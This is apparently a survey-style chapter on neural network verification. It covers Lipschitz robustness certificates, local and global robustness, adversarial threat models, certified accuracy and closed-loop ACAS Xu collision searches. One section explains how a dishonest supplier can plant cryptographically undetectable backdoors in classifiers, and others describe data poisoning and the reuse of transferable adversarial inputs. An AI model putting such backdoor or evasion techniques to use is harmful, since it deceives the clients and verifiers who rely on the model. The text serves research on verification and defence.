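No useful classifier can satisfy proximity if two outputs count as close only when they are the same class. We can blend a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps so small that each picture is close to the next. Proximity requires the class to stay the same at every step, so the dog ends up classified as a cat. The argument works for any definition of "close", as long as the input space is connected, so that small steps can lead from any input to any other. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, make the same point using balls, where a ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of a point. If a network must assign a single class within every ball, it must assign the same class to all inputs. A classifier with two classes must therefore violate proximity at the boundary between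 them.

A classifying network computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so similar inputs can have similar scores even when the network puts them in different classes. In the braking network from the first section, y falls steadily through zero at x = 2/3, where the brake switches abruptly from on to off.

The definition of smoothness has a different problem. It excludes nearly all the networks that people verify. ReLU has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative. The braking network has a corner at x = 0.5, in the middle of the interval for which the proof succeeded. The definition also admits functions that are useless for interpolation, such as 1/(1 + exp(−1000x)), which has derivatives of all orders but climbs from below 0.01 to above 0.99 as x moves from −0.005 to 0.005. A proof depends on how steep a function can get, not on whether it has corners.

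### The Lipschitz certificate

Proofs therefore replace both definitions with a distance between inputs, a radius ε, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input:

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L · distance(a, b) for all a and b.

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 despite its corner. The braking network's output falls at a rate of 1 below x = 0.5 and 3 above it, so its Lipschitz constant is 3. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a function that jumps from one class to the other has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope at the boundary is infinite. The method therefore works with scores.

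Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes how this leads to a certificate of local robustness. The margin of an input is the score of the winning class minus the score of a competitor. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, then moving the input by at most ε lowers the margin by at most L·ε. The winner stays the same throughout the ball if, for every competitor,

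margin > L · ε.

Suppose the margin is 0.9 and L is 2. Within a radius of 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 0.6, so the check certifies that radius. Within a radius of 0.5, the margin could fall by 1.0, which is more than 0.9, so the check doesn't certify that radius. The limit is 0.9/2 = 0.45. The network may still be robust at 0.5, because L is set by the network's steepest point and the network may be flatter around this input.

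The braking network's decision depends on the sign of y, so y serves as the margin. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.5, and with L = 3 the check certifies every radius below 1/6, which covers inputs between 1/3 and 2/3. The upper limit is exact because the brake switches off at 2/3, but the lower limit is far too cautious because y stays positive down to x = 0.

For larger networks, certifiers calculate an upper bound on L from the weights, layer by layer. The spectral norm of a layer's weights is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a change in its input. Multiplying these norms gives a bound for the whole network, since ReLU cannot lengthen a change. In the braking network, the first layer turns a change of 1 into changes of 2 and −1, which have a combined length of √5. The last layer subtracts one value from the other, which can lengthen a change by a factor of √2. The product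 is √10, or about 3.16, slightly above the true value of 3. This excess can grow with every layer, so the bound may be too loose to give useful certificates for a deep network that wasn't trained with this check in mind.

The method's advantage is speed. Murray reports that the check takes milliseconds per input, and he applied it to a full test set of 500,000 particle physics cases. The most recent work extends such certificates to models with billions of parameters, far larger than any network in the verification competition. However, the inequality assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can invalidate a certificate.

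Any certificate also depends on the chosen distance. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 by 28 grey pixels, one network that Murray examines is certified for 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so if the change is spread evenly, each pixel can move by only about 0.01. Most verification work instead uses the maximum distance, which is the largest change in any single pixel. With that distance, a radius of 0.3 lets all 784 pixels change by 0.3 at once, for a Euclidean distance of up to 8.4. Neither distance reliably measures whether two inputs mean the same thing. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance, and two almost identical headings are far apart if a sensor reports one as −π and the other as π.

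### Why local robustness became the usual specification

Engineers can write requirements in terms of a network's inputs when the inputs are few and each has a meaning. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks receive five measurements, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. One requirement is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". No comparable rule exists for the pixels that show a pedestrian. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) argues that specifying the right inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution directly. Local robustness avoids this problem by relying on a label for what the picture shows.

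The same difficulty arises in choosing which inputs to cover. Most combinations of pixels look like noise, and how a network classifies them does not matter. A specification should cover only the inputs that the network will encounter in use, a set that researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers usually approximate it with small regions around the training data. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same approximation with balls around the inputs of a test set. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still calls local robustness the specification that most verification work considers.

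A specification of this kind assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere in the ball, and that the balls together represent the inputs the system will receive. The first assumption is false if ε is too large, and the second is false if ε is too small. Whether any radius satisfies both has to be measured.

### How few new inputs the balls contain

Geng and colleagues examined the second assumption on MNIST. They state that balls around the training images, at radii a verifier can prove, contain 0 per cent of the test images. In their main example, a test image of the digit 1 lies at a maximum distance of 0.53 from the closest training image. But the network classifies an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. Any correct proof around that training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, so it cannot cover the test image.

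The example is typical. Geng and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. For every digit, the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. This helps explain why van Wesel and Goodloe count proximity among the properties that are hard to verify statistically. A direct test would need many pairs of close inputs with known labels, and MNIST does not have them at a distance of 0.05.

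Geng and colleagues propose replacing balls with neural activation patterns. For each digit, they record which ReLUs are on, and which are off, in at least 99 per cent of its training images. The specification then requires the network to answer "1" for every input that produces the pattern for 1, however far that input is from any known image. An existing verifier proved this, and the pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1, or 84 per cent. The patterns for the other digits cover between 71 and 82 per cent of their images.

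Coverage depends strongly on how strict the pattern is. If it includes only the ReLUs that behave the same way in all training images of a digit, 97 per cent of the test images follow their digit's pattern, but an input can match the patterns of two digits at once. Lowering the threshold to 90 per cent of the training images adds many more ReLUs to the pattern, and only 8 per cent of the test images then follow it. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), looks for the smallest pattern that still permits a proof.

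Such a proof establishes less than its coverage suggests. The pattern comes from the network itself, so the proof shows only that the network gives the same answer to all inputs that it processes in a certain way. If a badly written 7 produces the pattern for 1, the proof guarantees the wrong answer. The evidence that inputs with this pattern really are ones is empirical, a count on test images, and so it again depends on the i.i.d. assumption.

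### Close inputs that differ in class

The other assumption, that the correct label does not change within the ball, fails when the radius is large enough. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on an MNIST network with a proof of robustness up to a distance of 0.4. The proof guaranteed the correct label for 87 per cent of the test images under any change within that distance.

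The researchers looked for changes within the radius that would alter which digit a person sees. A program took a test image, found the closest training image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the pixels towards it. One of the researchers also altered images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent agreed on a new digit. At a radius of 0.4, the changes succeeded for 37 per cent of the program's 100 images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones.

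The network gave the program's images their original label 96 per cent of the time, as expected from the proof, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63 per cent. It agreed with people on 12 per cent of the 50 handmade images. The theorem was correct, but it guaranteed some wrong answers, such as labelling a 5 as a 3. The researchers constructed the images to cause this failure, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. They do show that "87 per cent robust accuracy" misdescribed what the proof had established.

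Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. When images were altered within a radius of 0.3 so that people saw a different digit, an ordinary network gave the new human label to 33 per cent of them, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size gave it to none. The sample was small, but the other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem without removing it.

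An aligned distance, as Tramèr and colleagues define it, would solve this. Under such a distance, every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because a developer who had one could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example per class and finding the closest. The common distances are clearly not aligned for ordinary photographs. When the researchers replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, the change had the same Euclidean size as random noise that left the bird perfectly recognisable.

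Outside image recognition, small changes in the input can cause large changes in the correct output without anyone trying to cause them. Chemists use the term "activity cliff" for two molecules that differ by a small group of atoms but have very different effects on the same biological target. A model that assumes proximity will predict similar effects for both, and a proof of local robustness around one molecule would certify the model's wrong prediction for the other.

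If proximity breaks down completely, a learner can do systematically worse than chance on new data, which van Wesel and Goodloe call anti-learning. Suppose there are three yes-or-no inputs, and the correct answer is "yes" if an odd number of them are "yes". Changing any one input reverses the answer. A learner trained on seven of the eight cases that gives the missing case the same answer as its closest neighbours will always be wrong, because all three neighbours differ from it in one input and so have the opposite answer. If each case is left out in turn, the learner gets 0 out of 8, while random guessing would get 4 on average. Reversing its answers would make it perfect, but only a developer who already knew how the inputs relate to the answers would have a reason to do that.

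### How far apart the classes lie

These failures don't show that proximity is a bad assumption at the radii researchers commonly use. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes are to each other in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of the classes in a larger collection. The table gives maximum distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

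| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Two balls of radius ε overlap only if their centres are at most 2ε apart, and all the distances are greater than 2ε. The researchers left out a few faulty images to obtain the figures. In SVHN, for example, they removed three of the 73,257 training images, because two were duplicates with different labels and one was mostly noise.

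Yang and colleagues also prove that separation of this kind makes a perfectly accurate and robust classifier possible. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and every possible member of one is at least 2r away from every member of the other. Define

f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / 2r,

and answer A when f is positive. A member of A has distance 0 to A and at least 2r to B, so f is at least 1. Moving x by some amount changes each of the two distances by at most that amount, so f has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. The certificate then holds for every radius below r, because 1 > (1/r) · ε. The same reasoning works for B with the sign reversed.

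Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict in these datasets, and that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy. Other researchers had suggested that making a classifier more robust must make it less accurate. The theorem shows that a good classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, because the formula uses the distance to all possible members of a class and a developer has only examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the robust training methods did much better on training data than on test data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) takes a similar view, that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

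The measurements by Yang and colleagues are compatible with those by Tramèr and colleagues because they concern different images. Half the smallest distance between MNIST classes is 0.37, but the program had already changed the digit in 21 of 100 images at a radius of 0.3. People can read images that lie between the classes, but the dataset doesn't contain them because its digits are centred and cleaned up. The distance between classes in a dataset is therefore only an upper limit on the safe radius. Yang and colleagues note that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions.

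The assumption that labels stay the same looks sound at the usual radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained to be robust within radii below 0.1 agreed with people on the altered digits less often than an ordinary network did. The larger problem is that balls this small can miss new images. In Geng's example, a ball around the closest training image would need a radius of 0.53 to reach the test image of a 1, yet within 0.4 a person with an image editor can turn most digits into other digits. So no single radius for MNIST both keeps the labels correct and covers new images.

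### Robustness for all inputs

Global robustness applies to every pair of close inputs, so it doesn't require choosing reference images. Because of the boundary argument, it cannot simply require close inputs to have the same class. Boetius and Leue discuss several alternatives, including a limit on how much the scores may change and an extra output that marks an input as too close to a boundary.

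*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) develops a third possibility, which uses the network's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from its scores. If the confidence at an input exceeds a threshold, every input within ε must get the same class. The network can then switch between two classes as long as its confidence stays below the threshold for at least ε on each side of the boundary. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) found in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that even networks that seem secure can fail this requirement. Their weaker version applies only when the confidence is high at both inputs, so the low-confidence zone needs a total width of ε instead of 2ε. This version suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person.

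Proofs of global robustness are much harder, because a counterexample consists of two inputs and the verifier has to analyse both runs of the network. Bounding the runs separately loses the fact that the inputs are close. If x can be anything from 0 to 1 and x′ differs from it by at most 0.1, separate bounds allow a difference of up to 1. The method of Athavale and colleagues tracks the difference directly, alongside the two runs. Earlier verifiers for confidence-based robustness had managed networks with 15 ReLUs, and this one handles a layer of 500, or six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. Its test cases include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises a person's activity from wearable sensors. Tools for local robustness handle larger networks, with thousands of neurons or more.

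Global robustness covers inputs that no dataset contains, but it does not guarantee correct answers. A network that confidently gives the same answer to every input satisfies it for any ε. The developer still needs labelled examples to show that the answers are right, and must choose a distance measure and a radius, even though an adversary can make changes that fall outside them.

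## Adversarial behaviour

Work on learned systems relies on two assumptions about adversaries, which people often confuse. The first is that nobody tampers with the system. Van Wesel and Goodloe list it among the assumptions about data, and any error rate from a test set depends on it, because the rate applies to inputs that arrive by chance. The second, weaker assumption is that anyone who does tamper stays within a threat model, a statement of what an adversary can see, change and repeat. Proofs of local robustness need only the second, because they allow for a stated kind of tampering, such as changing each colour value in a picture by at most 2 steps out of 255.

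*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, and describes a threat model as a game between an attacker and a defender. Defining the game means specifying which inputs the attacker can submit and what each side gains or loses. An intruder at a door with face recognition, for example, gains only if the system mistakes them for someone with access, not for another stranger.

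The definition of the game must also include what the attacker knows and who moves first. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker lacks this access but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can train on examples of it and usually wins. Defence is much harder when the attacker can study the finished model and adapt.

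### How a proof uses the threat model

In the specification "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", the threat model determines P, the set of allowed inputs. The proof covers every input in P, so it holds however much the attacker knows and however often they try. Defences without a proof have a worse record. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers show that a defence works against known attacks, and stronger or better-tuned attacks then weaken it.

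The statement "if P(x) then Q(f(x))" is true for any input outside P, whatever the network outputs, so the theorem would hold even if the network got every such input wrong. In the braking example, an attacker who can shift a sensor reading of 0.5 by 0.2 can stop the vehicle from braking, but one limited to a shift of 0.1 cannot.

In a benchmark, each certified ball is centred on an untouched image with a known label, but a system that computes certificates during use has to centre the ball on the image it receives, which someone may already have altered. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε to x′, and the system certifies x′ for a radius r. If r is at least ε, the clean image lies inside the certified ball and gets the same class as x′, so the tampering has not changed the answer. If r is smaller than ε, the clean image may get a different class. The certificate is therefore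 informative only if the developer knows a limit on how far the attacker can move an image.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* on the fact that adversarial examples can themselves receive certificates. This means nobody can tell from a certificate whether the input has been attacked or whether the answer is right. Certificates can even help an attacker, who can use the radius to rule out changes that cannot work. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend giving only trusted people access to certificates.

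### Choosing an input and repeating it

Goodfellow identifies two ways an attacker can violate the i.i.d. assumption. The attacker can choose unusual inputs that do not follow the distribution of the test data. They can also find one input that the model gets wrong and send it repeatedly, so the inputs are no longer independent.

His example of an unusual input is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading image recognition model gave it a single tag, "material". He had looked for a setting that would confuse the model but had not altered any pixels.

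An attacker who repeats a failing input can cause far more failures than would be expected from the measured error rate. If a classifier has an error rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who submits ordinary inputs at random needs 100 tries on average to find one that fails. The attacker then sends only that input, and every submission fails. Out of 1,000 submissions, about 900 fail, compared with about 10 for an ordinary user. Reducing the error rate to 0.01 per cent lengthens the search to about 10,000 tries, but every submission after that still fails. Hoeffding's inequality still gives a correct bound on the error rate for randomly drawn inputs, but the bound does not apply once the attacker repeats a chosen input.

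For this to work, the attacker must be able to recognise a failure and reproduce the input. Freezing the weights makes this easier because a frozen network repeats its mistakes exactly. Goodfellow suggests that, for security, developers should prefer models whose mistakes are hard to find, or models with a random element, so that the same input does not always produce the same mistake. A developer can also limit the number of inputs an attacker can try.

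However, attackers can search for such inputs on a model of their own, because inputs that fool one model often fool others. In a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow cites, researchers built images to fool four of five image classifiers and then tested the images on the fifth. The fifth labelled between 0 and 6 per cent of them correctly, depending on which classifier the researchers had left out.

The same problem affects percentages of certified images. One of the competition's CIFAR-10 networks had 66 per cent of its images certified, but this figure is relevant only if the attacker has to alter whatever images arrive. An attacker who can also choose the original image will choose one from the uncertified 34 per cent.

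### What norm balls leave out

Most robustness proofs use norm balls, which are balls defined by a norm, such as the Euclidean or maximum norm. Goodfellow explains that researchers adopted them because they could label altered images without looking at them. He considers norm balls useful for basic research but not a model of real attackers, who have no reason to stay inside them.

A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount. If a proof allows each colour value to change by at most 2 steps, it doesn't cover an image in which even one value changes by 3. Turning the camera slightly shifts every edge in the picture, and pixels at a sharp edge can go from dark to light. Fog changes nearly all the pixels at once. People can still read the sign in all these cases, but a norm-ball proof covers none of them unless the change is tiny. Researchers have proved robustness to rotations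 and some other meaningful changes, although Valentin (2022) found in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that these methods are severely limited in practice. Such proofs also need a stated set of inputs, such as all rotations up to a certain angle.

An attacker can leave a Euclidean ball by spreading tiny changes over the whole image. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by one step out of 255 is invisible, but it moves the image a Euclidean distance of √3072, or about 55 steps, which is outside a standard test radius of 36 steps.

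Instead of changing the input, some attackers may poison the training data by inserting examples that teach the network a wrong association. They may also cause memory faults in the hardware or choose weights that exploit rounding. A proof about a network trained on poisoned data is still valid, because it takes the weights as given, but it covers only the inputs in P, so the attacker can put the unwanted behaviour outside P.

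### Backdoors that no test can find

The supplier of a network may also be the adversary. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answers, and keeps a secret key to it. With the key, it can slightly change any application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank tests the classifier and finds nothing wrong, because applications with exactly the right change almost never occur by chance.

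The theorem concerns two classifiers, h from honest training and h̃ from a dishonest trainer. Whoever has the key can efficiently turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that h̃ puts in a different class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from h. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions:

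- **With access to answers only.** A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which h and h̃ differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **With access to the weights and training data.** For certain training methods, the backdoor remains undetectable even then. One is random Fourier features, an older alternative to deep networks, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other result, which they call preliminary, covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

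Cryptographers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The result for full access has not been extended to the deep networks in common use, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave this question open.

A classifier with an undetectable backdoor must be as accurate on test data as an honestly trained one, since a difference in accuracy would reveal the backdoor. Now suppose honest training produces a classifier that is robust at every input, while the backdoored version has an adversarial example near every input. An efficient verifier that was both sound and complete would accept the first and reject the second. That would detect the backdoor, which contradicts the theorem. So no such verifier can exist for a training method that allows undetectable backdoors.

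If a sound verifier proves that a delivered network is robust around an image, no backdoor can change the answer for that image within the proved radius. But where an undetectable backdoor is possible, an efficient sound verifier must also fail on almost all honest networks, because success would distinguish them from backdoored ones. The client then cannot tell whether a failed proof comes from a backdoor or from the limits of the verifier. Researchers already knew that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so some cases are probably intractable. The theorem implies that a dishonest supplier can also create such cases on purpose and make them look ordinary.

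Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and it would not help a client who also relies on the supplier to choose the algorithm. The client could train the network a little further, but some backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the client knows how much the backdoor changes inputs, but a supplier who knows the noise in advance can design the backdoor to withstand it.

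### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier or certificate proves robustness within a given radius. It is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy under the worst allowed change. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both figures for this reason.

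In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the margin between the scores directly gives a certificate. The table shows results for their largest model on each benchmark. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, CIFAR-100 has 100 and ImageNet has 1,000. Ordinary accuracy is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and all radii are Euclidean.

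| Benchmark | Radius | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 63.6 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The two rows for ImageNet come from separately trained networks. Training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points, and the network still had certificates for fewer than a quarter of the images. The competition's CIFAR-10 networks, with certificates for the maximum distance, also had lower ordinary and certified accuracy at the larger radius.

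Enlarging a network can lower its certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues quadrupled the size of a CIFAR-10 network, its ordinary accuracy rose from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Adding computer-generated training images raised certified accuracy to 54.9 per cent, which suggests that a shortage of data was much of the problem.

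Certificates also restrict the network's design. The attention mechanism in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of other image classifiers. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, works with any network, but it has to run the network many times for each answer, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

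Researchers disagree about whether the guarantee is worth this trade-off. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that it is, because a system that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to be safe against larger ones, which makes robustness within a norm ball a minimum requirement for security. Like the work of Yang and colleagues, it also casts doubt on the idea that accuracy and robustness fundamentally conflict. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users careless about everything it doesn't cover, and they call for research on how people understand such claims. Their objection is a prediction about users, and it does not count against a certificate whose threat model is clearly stated.

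### If there is no adversary

Valentin argues that a system without an adversary needs no protection from adversarial examples. Such examples must be carefully constructed, so they will almost never occur by chance if inputs are i.i.d. Brau and colleagues agree that small harmful changes are rare by chance. The test set also accounts for the ones that do occur, because it contains them at their natural rate. Under the i.i.d. assumption, a developer who wants fewer errors in ordinary use should choose the network with the highest ordinary accuracy, whether or not it has certificates.

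Goodfellow gives a way to calculate how common attacks must be before a defence pays off, if all errors are equally costly. Let a and b be the ordinary accuracies of an undefended and a defended network, and a′ and b′ their accuracies under attack. The defended network makes fewer errors if the share of attacked inputs is greater than

(a − b) / ((a − b) + (b′ − a′)).

Suppose an undefended network labels 80 per cent of ImageNet correctly and every attack on it succeeds. The defended network in the table with 57.0 per cent ordinary and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy is then more accurate overall if more than 23 / (23 + 41.2), or about 36 per cent, of inputs are attacked. For CIFAR-10, with an undefended network at 98 per cent and the same radius of 36/255, the threshold is about 6 per cent. The true thresholds may be lower, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under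 attack. Still, a system that is rarely attacked would lose accuracy by using either defended network.

The argument depends on how rarely harmful patterns occur by chance. Suppose one camera frame in a billion contains such a pattern. A fleet of 10,000 cars recording 30 frames per second around the clock takes about 26 billion frames a day, so it would record about 26 harmful ones. A single bad frame may do no harm if the next one is correct. But failures can also repeat without an attacker, which violates the i.i.d. assumption. A network that misreads a particular faded sign may do so every time a commuter drives past, and in every other car that uses the same network.

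Where adversaries exist, Valentin recommends keeping the model and its training data secret and preventing physical access to the sensors and computers. He points out that someone who can reach the hardware could replace parts or change the code, and no proof about the network would help. But secrecy is a weak defence when attacks transfer between models, and operators cannot keep attackers off public roads. Valentin also advises against requiring formal defences for certification, partly because verifiers in 2021 could handle only small networks. That reason is weaker now, but his objection that norm balls represent neither natural changes nor real attacks still holds.

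The argument that no protection is needed therefore holds for systems whose inputs outsiders cannot influence and whose errors benefit nobody. A network that estimates the fuel level from sensors inside an aircraft's tanks is a plausible example, provided the maintenance staff and the supplier are trustworthy. The argument doesn't hold for malware detection, face recognition at an entrance or loan decisions, where the people who supply the inputs can gain from a wrong answer. Road sign recognition is in between, because most drivers will never meet a sign altered to fool a car, but anyone can alter one, and the altered sign would affect every car that passes.

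## The operating environment: a collision-avoidance system proved in parts and unsafe as a whole

A network that controls a machine influences its own next inputs, as in the braking example. A proof that the vehicle stops in time therefore needs assumptions about the operating environment, such as the road's grip and the obstacle's movements, even if nobody tampers with the sensors.

The oldest benchmark in neural network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Since 2017, researchers have proved many statements about an early set of its networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed these networks together with the motion of the two aircraft and found collisions.

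### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems intended to replace the collision-warning systems in today's aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance the best advice for each combination of positions, headings and speeds, and stored the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even when thinned out by a factor of about 180, the ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space.

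The prototype has 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Every second, the system selects one based on its previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine possibilities). That network receives the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

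### A true property that does not prevent collisions

Open-loop verification examines a single output of the network. One of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties, for example, requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 problems in total. The first verifier took from seconds to days per problem and did not finish some. Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per problem in the 2026 competition.

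A network can satisfy this property and still steer the aircraft into the intruder. Suppose it alternates every second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn. Every output is a turn, as the property requires, but the heading never changes by more than 1.5 degrees and the aircraft flies almost straight. The property also doesn't cover intruders approaching from behind.

Closed-loop verification includes the physical surroundings. Let s(t) be the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft after t seconds, and let F describe how they move in one second. Then

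s(t + 1) = F(s(t), f(s(t))),

where f is the network's advice. The system is safe if no sequence that begins with the aircraft far apart ever reaches a collision. An open-loop proof concerns only f. Assumptions about the environment enter through F, which is a mathematical model of the world outside the network. A few equations suffice for two aircraft in steady flight, but a model of everything that a general AI system can affect would be a far larger undertaking.

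### Searching backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran made five assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies in a straight line.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.
- Turns have exactly the advised rate of 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- The sensors have no noise.
- The aircraft obeys all advice at once and exactly.

A safety proof under these assumptions would be little evidence that the system is safe when pilots react late or intruders turn. Finding a collision is more informative, because a real intruder may well fly straight, and the system should at least cope with that. Bak and Tran count a collision when the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude, which is called a near mid-air collision in aviation. The aircraft must start each encounter more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the range at which the system begins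 to give advice.

Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. They modify the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings before it consults a network. The rounded system has a finite number of possible inputs, so they can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its layers.
2. They divide all possible collisions into small sets. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 sets of positions, 11 of own speeds, 12 of intruder speeds and 240 of headings. Multiplying these by 5 previous pieces of advice and 2 cases for altitude (level or changing) gives 1,267,200 partitions.
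3. For each partition, they calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
4. They run the networks on these earlier states and keep only the ones in which the system would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
5. They repeat the last two steps. If no earlier states remain, the partition is safe. If the aircraft end up more than 60,760 feet apart, there is a path from a permitted start to a collision.
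6. They replay that path on the original system without rounding. If it no longer ends in a collision, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again.

If a collision found in the rounded system also occurs when replayed with the original networks, the original system is unsafe. A proof that the rounded system is safe, however, does not guarantee that the original is. Bak and Tran show that repeated refinement must eventually produce either such a collision or such a proof.

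### Collisions within a minute

The attempt to prove safety at all speeds usually revealed a collision in the original system within a minute of computing. The table lists four cases from this and later searches that Bak and Tran describe, with speeds in feet per second.

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | Altitude | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Same | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away |
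| 114 | 1,100 | Same | The system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | Changing | The system keeps advising a right turn during the last seconds |
| 111 | 390 | Same | The advice switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

In the second case, the intruder comes from behind and the slower aircraft is already moving out of its way. From Bak and Tran's starting positions, the two would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the system advises a right turn after seven seconds and keeps turning the slower aircraft right until the two are 254 feet apart.

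The last case probably results from the angle jumping between −π and π as the intruder passes behind the aircraft. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes many of the errors in a simplified version of the system. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which change gradually.

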